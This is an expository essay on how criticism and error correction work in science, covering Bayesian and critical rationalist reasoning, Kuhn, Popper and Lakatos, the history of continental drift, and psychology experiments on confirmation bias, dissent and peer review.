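A Bayesian weighs the objection against everything else. When deciding whether to build the bridge, she asks how likely a spring flood is to carry away the piers and how bad that would be. At a probability of 2%, she shouldn't build if a collapse would cost a hundred times what the bridge is worth. If it would cost only ten times the bridge's worth, she should build, even though the objection is still unanswered.

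When someone raises a problem with floods, a critical rationalist engineer has to show what is wrong with the objection, change the bridge's design, or abandon the design. She doesn't weigh the objection against the bridge's low price and handsome arches, because they don't answer it, and neither does having dealt with nine other objections. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, one of a series of letters published on a blog, argues that this approach leads people to look for new options. When a friend was deciding whether to quit his job, the letter's author didn't compare the expected values of quitting and staying, but asked whether he could go part-time, take a leave of absence or change whatever was making him unhappy. This was good advice, although a Bayesian could have added those options to the calculation once somebody had thought of them.

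The letter also objects to credences that no data constrain. If one person says 2% and another says 20%, and neither can point to records or simulations, each learns how confident the other feels but nothing about floods. Where good records exist, the Bayesian has the better method because she can use frequencies, and Miller's trouble with the aspirin shows how awkward it is to do without them. Where the 2% is invented, the engineer would learn more by asking her colleague how high the water would have to rise and which pier would fail first.

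## How does this compare with how scientific communities change their minds?

An engineer who accepts an objection to her bridge can start redesigning it right away, but a scientific theory can be harder to change because thousands of people may have learned it from the same textbooks and built their instruments around it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientific communities set aside most objections to their basic theories, and that science works well partly because they do.

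Kuhn used the word *paradigm* for an achievement that a field takes as its model, such as Newton's mechanics, along with the laws, instruments and worked examples that students learn from it. Scientists spend most of their time on what he called *normal science*, solving puzzles with the paradigm's help. A chemist might guess that an unknown sample contains a rare-earth salt, and then test the guess. If the guess fails, colleagues will doubt the chemist's skill rather than the theories of chemistry.

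An *anomaly* is an observation that doesn't fit the paradigm. The point at which the Moon comes closest to the Earth shifts over time, and for sixty years after Newton's first calculation his theory accounted for only half of the shift. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the fault lay in how mathematicians had applied the theory, and that the law could stay as it was. Kuhn thought this kind of patience was normal and necessary, because there are always anomalies, and a scientist who stops to examine every one will seldom get significant work done. (Astronomers were just as patient about Mercury's orbit, and there the theory did turn out to be at fault.)

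Sometimes an anomaly goes unexplained for so long, or matters so much, that the field enters a *crisis*. Chemists in the eighteenth century believed that burning bodies give off a substance, phlogiston. But many metals gain weight when roasted, though losing a substance should make them lighter. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston might have negative weight, and others that particles of fire enter the metal as phlogiston leaves. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases, which Kuhn took as a typical sign of crisis. The crisis ended when Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as the absorption of part of the air, and most chemists adopted his new paradigm.

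Kuhn (1962) held that scientists never give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it, because they can't do research without one. Deutsch later set a similar condition for calling a theory refuted, but for a different reason. Kuhn also held that logic and experiment alone can never settle the choice between two paradigms, so scientists have to persuade one another. A critical rationalist can accept this, since Duhem had already shown that logic leaves a choice, and still ask whether the arguments that persuaded scientists were good.

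### Would constant criticism stop research?

Kuhn compared changing a paradigm to retooling a factory, which is worth the expense only when the old tools no longer do the job. He also thought that resistance to change helps people find serious faults. Scientists who trust a theory build precise instruments to measure what it predicts, and without precise expectations they would not notice that something had gone wrong. Because they don't give up a theory easily, the anomalies that finally change their minds are ones that affect the most basic parts of what they know.

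Kuhn put this to Popper at a London colloquium in July 1965, and *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) contains an expanded version of the debate. Popper had traced science back to the critical discussions of the early Greek philosophers. Kuhn replied that philosophers debate fundamentals endlessly, and that in astronomy and mathematics "it is precisely the abandonment of critical discourse" that marks the change to a science. He thought that Popper's favourite tests, such as the 1919 eclipse expedition that supported Einstein, were real but very rare.

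Popper admitted that he had been only dimly aware of normal science before he read Kuhn. But he thought the normal scientist was "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone whose teachers had passed on a technique without encouraging questions about it. He considered this a danger to science and even to civilisation. He also denied that one paradigm usually dominates a field. Physicists, for example, have argued since antiquity about whether matter is continuous or made of atoms, and the argument has been fruitful. He also rejected the idea that people must agree on fundamentals before they can criticise each other. He said that such disagreement makes discussion harder, but that Kuhn was wrong to treat it as making discussion impossible.

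In the same reply Popper said he had always stressed "the need for some dogmatism", because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. This concession is sensible, but it brings him nearer to Kuhn than the rest of his reply suggests. The philosopher Zuzana Parusniková finds it alarming because Popper had no criterion for how much dogmatism is right, and without one scientists could allow more and more of it until criticism is optional.

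Kuhn's account may also be closer to the error-correction view than it appears. Schindler (2024) argues in *Normal science* that normal science is neither uncritical nor dogmatic. On this reading, scientists have good reasons for relying on a paradigm, and they postpone dealing with anomalies for practical reasons. The case of the Moon's orbit fits this well, since mathematicians kept working on the discrepancy for the whole sixty years.

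Neither man had much historical evidence, and a few chosen episodes can make either account look right. The historian Pearce Williams told the same colloquium that Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity look like pure puzzle-solving, while his diary and letters show that he had been testing basic ideas about matter and force since 1821. By contrast, physicists spent 1870 to 1900 mapping the spectra of the elements ever more precisely, and refuted very little.

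### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos wanted to keep Popper's view that scientists change their minds for good reasons, while allowing for the stubbornness Kuhn had described. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a *research programme*, instead of one theory at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the parts of a programme. The *hard core* consists of the claims everyone in the programme refuses to give up, such as Newton's laws. The *protective belt* around it consists of background assumptions, which scientists change when a prediction fails. The programme also includes hints about what to change, such as the one Le Verrier followed when he looked for unseen planets.

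Scientists can be stubborn in this way for a long time and still turn out to be right. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the others over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and nobody detected the shift until 1838. In the meantime, his followers kept the hard core and correctly argued that their instruments weren't precise enough to detect it.

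Lakatos distinguished this from obstinacy by what the changes achieve. A programme is *progressive* if its new theories predict things nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if they predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and it came back as he had said. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society. When it took place in Russia, Marxists explained the failed prediction afterwards. Lakatos's standard applies Popper's rule against ad hoc changes to a series of changes instead of a single one.

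The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, objected that this standard sets no point at which scientists must abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time and never have to stop. If Lakatos sets a limit, they can ask why they shouldn't wait a little longer, and he has no answer, because he himself complained that Popper's rules condemned theories too soon.

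A research programme that has been judged to be degenerating can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, judged that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were degenerating compared with attempts to explain them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported that scores within the same populations had risen massively from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. This finding put the environmental programme ahead of the hereditary one.

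Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists what to do. They could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record. Feyerabend objected that Lakatos could then condemn scientists' choices but never forbid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed reply in Lakatos's letters and regards the problem as still open. Still, the fact that a programme has predicted nothing new for thirty years is relevant to a funder, even if no rule determines whether to fund it.

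### Criticism as a property of groups

Feyerabend's objection is most damaging if everyone in a field has to make the same decision. Darrell Rowbottom argues in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science* that Kuhn and Popper were both wrong to expect every scientist to behave alike at any given time. Some members of a group can develop the ruling theory while others attack it. Feyerabend made a similar point in 1970, arguing that in science, holding on to old ideas and inventing new ones happen at the same time, rather than in alternating periods as Kuhn had supposed.

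The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) explains why a group might want such a split. Suppose ten chemists are working on a problem that could be solved by either of two methods. If all ten use the more promising method, they have a 60% chance of success. If nine use it, their chance falls only to 57%. The tenth chemist, working alone on the other method, has a 15% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, this split raises the group's chance from 60% to about 63% (1 − 0.43 × 0.85). Yet if each chemist picks the method more likely to work, nobody will try the other.

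Kitcher noticed that ambition can correct this. In a group of ten, each chemist has at most a 6% chance of getting the credit. If she goes alone, she has a 15% chance of solving the problem. Even if she gets credit only when the other nine fail, her chance of getting it is about 6.5%. So a selfish chemist may do more for the group than a dispassionate one. The model's weakness is that it assumes people know these probabilities, which they rarely do for a new idea.

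Kevin Zollman studied how a group can abandon a good idea by sharing results too quickly. His paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models researchers who choose between two methods and want the one that succeeds more often. For example, doctors might have an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better to her, then updates on her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with. If every doctor sees everyone's results, a few unlucky early ones can turn them all against the new treatment. They then stop using it, so they never get the evidence that would correct the mistake.

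In simulations, groups with fewer links between members took longer to agree but more often settled on the better method, because some doctors hadn't heard about the discouraging results and kept trying it. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, which gives some support to Popper's remark about dogmatism. But few links and strong opinions together made things worse, because the group stayed divided for too long. Zollman compared this with the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

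This result comes from a model and depends on its settings. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that fewer links help mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that the two methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers and each collects little data. When the evidence is clear, fast communication is better.

Dividing the work also doesn't help if the two camps ignore each other. Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), set out four conditions that a community has to meet for criticism to be effective:

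- There are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- People respond to criticism, and over time some of them change their views because of it.
- Critics and defenders share at least some standards, so that an objection can be relevant to both.
- Intellectual authority is spread evenly enough that people judge an objection by its content, not by the rank of whoever makes it.

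When the higher authorities in Vienna stopped the commission on childbed fever, they shut down a venue for criticism. Longino's conditions don't guarantee that a community will find the truth, and they don't settle how much response to criticism is enough, which is Parusniková's question about dogmatism. But they do explain how critical rationalism can survive the discovery that individual scientists are stubborn. Popper compared scientists to masons working on a cathedral, who share the work, so not every scientist has to question the foundations.

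### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America roughly match, and some rock formations that end at one coast continue on the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum an ocean, are found in both southern Africa and South America. Glacial deposits of about the same age occur in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, including some places that are now hot.

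Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the sea. Wegener objected that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser material, so a bridge of continental rock could not have sunk to the bottom. This was a good objection because it relied on a fact about the crust that most of his opponents accepted. In response, some of them proposed narrower bridges.

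Geology before Wegener fits Popper's picture better than Kuhn's. Many European geologists thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that parts of its crust had collapsed to form the oceans. Many Americans thought continents and oceans had always been roughly where they are now. The field had no dominant theory, and geologists had been arguing about fundamentals for decades.

Wegener's explanation of why the continents moved was much weaker than his case that they had. He suggested that a slight effect of the Earth's rotation pushed them away from the poles and that the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon dragged them west. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys raised two sound objections. He calculated that these forces were far too weak, and argued that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within about a year. He also argued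 that the rock of the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through.

Jeffreys's calculation refuted one explanation of how the continents had moved, but not the claim that they had moved, which rested on the rocks and fossils. Wegener saw the difference, and wrote in the last edition of his book, in 1929, that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared. Many of his opponents treated the missing cause as a refutation of the whole idea. That was hasty, since geologists had accepted the ice ages long before anyone could explain them. But it was fair to call the theory problematic in Deutsch's sense, because it seemed to conflict with what physicists knew about the strength of rock.

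Wegener relied on measurements that had Greenland moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, and critics rightly distrusted them. The North Atlantic actually widens by about two centimetres a year, so his most direct evidence was wrong, although his main claim was true. Jeffreys and others also objected that the coastlines matched badly, but they were mistaken. In 1965 Edward Bullard and two colleagues used a computer to fit the continents together along their underwater edges, about 900 metres down, and found only small gaps and overlaps.

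Kuhn's account fits the reception of continental drift in the 1920s fairly well. After an American symposium on drift in 1926, the geologist Rollin Chamberlin repeated a colleague's remark that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to forget the last seventy years and start again. That is a complaint about how much work retooling would take. Kuhn also noted that astronomers ignored Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre eighteen centuries before Copernicus, because their existing system was not yet in trouble. Most geologists of 1926 felt no crisis either. But those at the symposium had met to discuss the foundations of their field, which Kuhn thought mature scientists do only when those foundations are in danger.

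Lakatos's terms fit the structure of the debate over the next thirty years. Supporters of drift kept the hard core, that the continents had moved, and replaced the part that Jeffreys had refuted. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive elements keeps the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and that these currents carry the continents. Jeffreys's calculation about tides did not apply to this mechanism. But nobody could yet test Holmes's idea, and the programme had produced no striking new prediction, so by Lakatos's standard it was stalled at best.

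A geologist who applied that standard in 1945 would probably have abandoned drift, and would have been wrong to think it false. Feyerabend had warned about this kind of mistake. It doesn't follow that every geologist should have stayed with drift. Kitcher's division of labour suggests that a small minority was about right, and drift did have a small minority of supporters. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit spent months in South America in 1923 comparing its rocks with those at home, and he defended drift in a book in 1937. Drift had more supporters in the southern continents, where the evidence was easiest to see. Zollman's model predicts such local pockets of support, but it fits this case only loosely, because northern geologists could read du Toit and most weren't convinced. It is also unclear how much the minority mattered, since most of the decisive evidence came from people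 who had gone to sea for other reasons.

In the early 1950s Marie Tharp, who mapped the ocean floor, noticed a deep valley running along the ridge in the middle of the Atlantic. It looked as if the floor was splitting there. Her colleague Bruce Heezen dismissed this idea as "girl talk", and accepted it only after a map of undersea earthquakes showed that they lined up along her valley. In 1962 the geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at such ridges, spreads outward and eventually sinks back into the Earth.

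In 1963 two Cambridge geophysicists, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, saw how to test this. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses. If Hess was right, the sea floor should carry magnetic stripes parallel to each ridge, with the same pattern mirrored on either side. Measurements from the research ship *Eltanin* in the South Pacific, which became known in 1966, showed a nearly perfect mirror image. The widths of the stripes also matched the reversal dates that other researchers had worked out from lava on land. In 1968 a drilling ship found that the oldest sediment at each site on the Atlantic floor was older at sites farther from the ridge.

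These results showed that continents can move without ploughing through the sea floor. A continent and the sea floor next to it move together as parts of one plate, and new floor fills the gap behind them. The results did not support the forces Wegener had proposed or refute Jeffreys's argument against ploughing. Most geologists accepted the new account by about 1970, while the forces that drive the plates were still in dispute. Jeffreys continued to reject it until his death in 1989.

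Lakatos's account fits this last stage best, because the programme made surprising predictions that came true within a few years. Popper's fits almost as well, because the stripes could easily have failed to match, and nobody who believed in fixed continents had a good explanation of why they matched. Kuhn is right that geologists gave up the old view only once they had a new one, and then did so quickly. But there was little sign of the crisis he thought usually comes first. He told the London colloquium, though, that a competing theory can start such a period of change without a crisis, and that describes the 1960s better.

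Longino's conditions help explain the delays. Tharp had the evidence before she had the standing to be heard. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea as Vine and Matthews in the same year, but two journals rejected his paper. Neither failure held geology back for long, because Heezen changed his mind within about a year and Vine and Matthews published their paper. If they had not published it, the stripes might have gone unexplained for longer, even though Morley already had the explanation.

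## Does looking for criticism lead people to better answers?

Popper's argument for criticism is about logic, and it doesn't show that people who look for faults in their ideas end up with better ones. They may look in the wrong places, or find a fault and keep the idea anyway. Psychologists have been testing both possibilities since 1960, when Peter Wason gave some London students a puzzle about numbers.

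In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) asked 29 psychology undergraduates to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that the numbers had to be in increasing order, but he started by telling the students only that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. They wrote down other sets, and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. A typical student guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos, tried sets like 8, 10, 12, and was told each time that the set fitted.

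Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule first and one never announced anything. The six tried eight sets on average, and for every set that agreed with the reasons they had written down, they tried about 1.8 that conflicted with them. The others averaged fewer than four sets, very few of which conflicted with their reasons. These results fit Popper's advice, but because the six chose their own method and also did twice as much testing, we can't tell whether the method or the extra testing helped them.

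Perhaps more worryingly, some students didn't use Wason's criticism even though it was correct and clear. Of the 31 sets the students proposed immediately after announcing a wrong rule, 16 still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two. After hearing that this was wrong, the student suggested getting the third number by adding the difference between the first two to the second, which is the same rule.

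Psychologists came to call this sort of behaviour *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* notes that Wason made strong claims about human irrationality when most writers on reasoning thought people were rational.

### When a supporting case can refute an idea

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that researchers had confused testing sets that should fit a guess with avoiding refutation. Wason's students mostly tried sets they expected to fit the rule, which Klayman and Ha call *positive tests*. But a positive test can refute a guess. Positive tests of the guess "numbers going up in twos" failed to refute it in Wason's puzzle only because every set that goes up in twos also fits the actual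 rule, "numbers going up". The table shows what would have happened to the same guess under other rules.

| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess refute it? | Can a set that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Any three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | No |
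| Numbers going up in twos | No | No |

Semmelweis was in the situation shown in the first row when he blamed only matter from corpses. More deaths from corpse matter would always have fit his idea. The deaths that followed the examination of the cancer patient refuted it, because he had expected no harm in that case.

Positive tests are usually the better choice when the thing to be explained is rare. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a doctor has a theory about who gets it that also picks out 1% of people. Since the two groups are the same size, the healthy people she wrongly includes must be as numerous as the sick people she wrongly leaves out. In general, if both groups make up a share p of the population, then:

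p × (chance that someone she includes is healthy) = (1 − p) × (chance that someone she leaves out is sick)

A doctor may have a theory about who has a disease when half the people it includes are healthy. If she tests the people it includes, one test in two will refute the theory. If she tests people it leaves out, only about one in 200 will be sick and so refute it. Checking only the people she expects to be ill is therefore the quicker way to find out that she is wrong, even though it may look biased.

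This calculation assumes that the theory is about as broad as it should be. Wason's students guessed a rule that was far too narrow and had no way of knowing it. They may also have reasonably assumed that Wason chose 2, 4, 6 as a clue. Carruth's *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing* (2008) describes a later version of the puzzle whose designers led people to think the first three numbers were random. Of these people, 55% found the rule, compared with 24% of those who got the usual instructions.

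### Telling people to look for faults

If people don't look for refutations by themselves, the obvious remedy is to tell them to. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney of Bowling Green State University tried this in 1977. They built a simulated world on a computer screen, where people fired particles at triangles, squares and discs, some bright and some dim. Dim objects stopped the particles, but the first screens made it look as if triangles did, and about half the participants believed this. These people then chose between pairs of further experiments. The researchers had told seven of them to confirm their hypothesis, six to disconfirm it and seven to test it.

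The instructions had no significant effect, but with groups this small, only a large effect would have shown up. Carruth reports that the researchers classed about 70% of the choices as confirming. That classification was questionable, because firing at a bright triangle counted as confirming but would have refuted the idea about triangles. Carruth repeated this part of the experiment with 183 people, 24 of whom he later excluded for inaccurate answers. He tried six sets of instructions, including one telling people to disconfirm and one that supplied a rival hypothesis, and again they made no difference to how many positive tests people chose.

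Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) easily got people working on Wason's puzzle to test sets of numbers that should break the rule they had guessed, but these people were no better at finding the right rule. Waiting until people had a firm hypothesis before telling them to attack it didn't help either. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at every step made them do worse.

*A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (Gorman and Gorman, 1984) found the opposite. People told to disconfirm their guesses solved the puzzle significantly more often than people told to confirm them or given no strategy. The results seem to differ because the Gormans didn't tell anyone whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. In the earlier studies, the experimenter told people when a rule they announced was wrong, so they had a perfectly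 reliable critic and less need to criticise themselves. Scientists don't have such a critic, which makes the Gormans' version more like research.

Changing the question worked better than any instruction. In their last experiment, Tweney and colleagues told people that every set of three numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED" and asked for the rule behind each. DAX was the old rule, increasing numbers, and MED was everything else. The puzzle is logically the same, but 60% of people now found the DAX rule at their first announcement. They did so with fewer attempts to disconfirm than people made in the earlier experiments. Each time they tried a set they expected to be a MED, they were also testing the limits of their idea about DAX. This result fits rather well with Deutsch's view that a theory needs a good rival before anyone can refute it, since people who had a second idea to develop found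 the faults in the first without trying to.

### Criticism that comes too early

Looking for refutations can make people's answers worse in a harder simulated world. Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney built one in 1978 with 27 objects, two-thirds of which had invisible boundaries that deflected particles. They gave half the participants long instructions on the value of falsification, but most people still looked for confirmation. The few who readily dropped a hypothesis when a result contradicted it finished further from the truth than they had started.

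Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt, in *When Falsification Fails*, made the world even more complicated and had 20 science students each work in it for two hours. They taught ten of them to generate several hypotheses and try to refute them, and let the other ten use their own methods. The trained students did significantly worse, even though they said afterwards that they had nearly always followed the advice.

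Testing a true idea can lead someone to reject it, as one student's mistake shows. He correctly suspected that something invisible surrounded a white rectangle, and he tested the idea by firing a particle through the rectangle from close by. The particle wasn't deflected, and after two more shots he gave up the idea. But the boundary deflects only particles that come from outside it, and he had fired from inside. He blamed his conjecture when the error was in a background assumption. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, and it is hard for a beginner to deal with because he knows so little about the background.

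The study was small, and it combined advice to consider several hypotheses with advice to try to refute them, so the first may have caused the problem rather than the second. Garavan and colleagues suggest three explanations: the advice overloaded people, it made refutation an end in itself, and it led them to take bad results too seriously. They acknowledge that they based these on watching the students, not on systematic measurement. They also gave half of each group a map of earlier results to test whether criticism works better once people know more, but most of the students ignored the map.

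*Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) provides some evidence on this question. It examined how people revise a hypothesis after a refutation. Garavan and colleagues describe the version Dunbar published in 1993. Participants in a simulated genetics laboratory had learned about genes that switch other genes on, but the genes in the experiment worked by switching others off. All 20 started with the wrong idea. By the end, 13 still held it and three more kept parts of it. The people who found the answer had made it their goal to explain the surprising results, while the others extended the old idea to cover them. In a second experiment, Dunbar added a gene that did switch another on, so people could first confirm what they expected, and more of them then discovered the other mechanism.

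So Popper's remark about the need for some dogmatism has experimental support, though it comes from students working for a few hours on artificial problems. An idea probably needs some successes before people can learn much from a failure, because until then nobody can tell a false idea from a bad test. False results make it even harder to tell. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Michael Gorman warned people that some of the answers to their tests in Wason's puzzle might be wrong. When none were wrong, 79% still found the rule, but when a fifth were, only 13% did, although people kept repeating their tests to check.

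### Leaving the criticism to somebody else

People who find it hard to attack their own ideas may do better with a critic. A University of Maine dissertation, *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), tested this with a card game in which players had to work out the rule governing the order of play. Players with a partner whose job was to disprove their hypotheses discovered more than twice as many rules as players with no strategy. In a second experiment everyone had a partner, and the gain appeared only if the partner tried to disprove the player's ideas or the player was told to, so having a partner was not enough by itself. Combining the two was no better than either alone. The partners seem to have helped mainly by playing more informative cards.

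The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument, which would explain why a second person helps. People who want to convince others benefit from finding reasons for their own side, so they are biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, but their listeners examine those arguments more carefully to avoid being fooled. On this account, confirmation bias does harm when a person reasons alone or with people who already agree, but does little harm in a discussion between people who disagree, because each side looks for faults in the other's arguments.

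Mercier and three colleagues tested part of this in 2016. People solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons. A few minutes later, they judged what they thought were other people's answers and reasons, but one of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. This is good evidence that people judge arguments better when they think someone else made them, but it doesn't show that reasoning evolved for that purpose.

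Discussion can also help people correct mistakes. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students another of Wason's puzzles, in which they had to pick the cards that could show a rule to be false. Of those working alone, 9% chose correctly, compared with about three-quarters of the small groups. People can recognise the answer to this puzzle once somebody explains it, which is not true of most disputes.

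### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group, to get the benefit of dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one of the experiments in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with real disagreement. Each participant favoured a low award in a compensation case and believed she was discussing it with others, one of whom argued for a high award. Some participants were told that this was the person's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. In fact the messages were scripted, and the arguments were identical.

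Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter prompted more thinking in new directions. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers counted and graded the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than each of three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position she argued, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew.

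These experiments suggest that an objection's effect on listeners depends on who makes it and why, though Popper was surely right that its truth doesn't. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of her devil's advocates believed what she was saying. Perhaps listeners feel free to ignore anything said as part of an assigned role.

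Devil's advocates can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer over their plans. A manager can also appoint a critic right away, but she can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. She can only choose people who already do, and avoid punishing them for it. Nemeth's studies also measured how people thought and how good judges found their solutions, which doesn't show whether the solutions were right. Nemeth thinks a dissenter helps even when he is wrong, because he breaks the majority's hold on the others.

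### How many errors do reviewers find?

Scientific journals rely on *peer review*, in which other researchers in the field look for faults in a paper and advise the editor whether to accept it. Experimenters can test peer review by deliberately adding faults to a paper.

*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), by Sara Schroter and colleagues, describes a test of 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The researchers put nine major errors and five minor ones into each of three papers and sent them to the reviewers. On average the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Some then attended a training workshop, others received a training package to use at home, and the rest had no training. The average rose only to 2.7 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third, and training accounted for little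 of the difference. Reviewers most often caught a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

A reviewer who finds three of a paper's nine errors has still helped, and three reviewers who notice different things will find more together. But an editor can't treat review as a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a paper with a major error would often pass.

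The faults reviewers find also depend on what they want to be true. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. They judged it much more harshly when the results went against their theoretical views. The manuscripts happened to contain a small factual error, which about 70% of the reviewers who got unwelcome results pointed out, compared with only a quarter of those who got welcome results. This bias is unfair to the author, but it also supports Mercier and Sperber, because the reviewers who wanted to find a fault were better at finding one.

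Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, also found that advanced science students and working scientists on opposite sides of a controversy rated reports more highly when they agreed with their own beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger in those with strong beliefs. Some of this preference may be reasonable. Physicists were right to be more suspicious of the OPERA experiment, which reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, than they would have been of one that reported no such thing. The preference becomes a problem when everyone who checks a paper shares the same belief, because nobody has a motive to look hard for errors.

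### From finding an error to correcting it

These trials measured whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether authors then fix them. Some authors do fix them. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues had experts grade 111 papers as submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine* and again after review and editing, without telling them which version they had. The later versions were better on 33 of 34 points, with some of the largest gains in how frankly authors discussed the limits of their studies. The improvements were modest, and we can't tell from the study how much came from the reviewers and how much from the editors. It probably matters a great deal that these authors had to answer the criticism to get their papers published in the journal.

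Researchers face much less pressure to address criticism after publication. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy examined papers that other researchers had tried and failed to replicate. Only 12% of later citations of these papers acknowledged the failure, even though it had been reported in well-known journals. Most authors who relied on the findings either hadn't noticed the failure or didn't mention it.

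*Adversarial collaboration* is an attempt to close this gap. Scientists who disagree design a study together and state beforehand which results would count against each of them, which makes the outcome harder to reinterpret. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea. In April 2025, *Nature* published one of the most ambitious examples, in which the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness against each other. *Global neuronal workspace* theory holds that a person is conscious of something when her brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a network act on one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain.

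Supporters of both theories and researchers with no stake in either agreed on the predictions and registered them in advance. The consortium then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
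|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back; the front adds nothing | At the front as well | Both areas revealed the kind of image, but the front revealed little about some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| When? | At the back, for as long as the image lasts | At the front, in one burst when the image appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back lasted; the front showed hardly any second burst |
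| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back with each other, for as long as the image lasts | The front with visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between front and visual areas |

Each theory had therefore failed on a point its own supporters had called important. Integrated information theory predicted synchrony that was missing, which mattered because, under the theory, consciousness consists in connections within the network. The workspace theory predicted a second burst, which was also missing.

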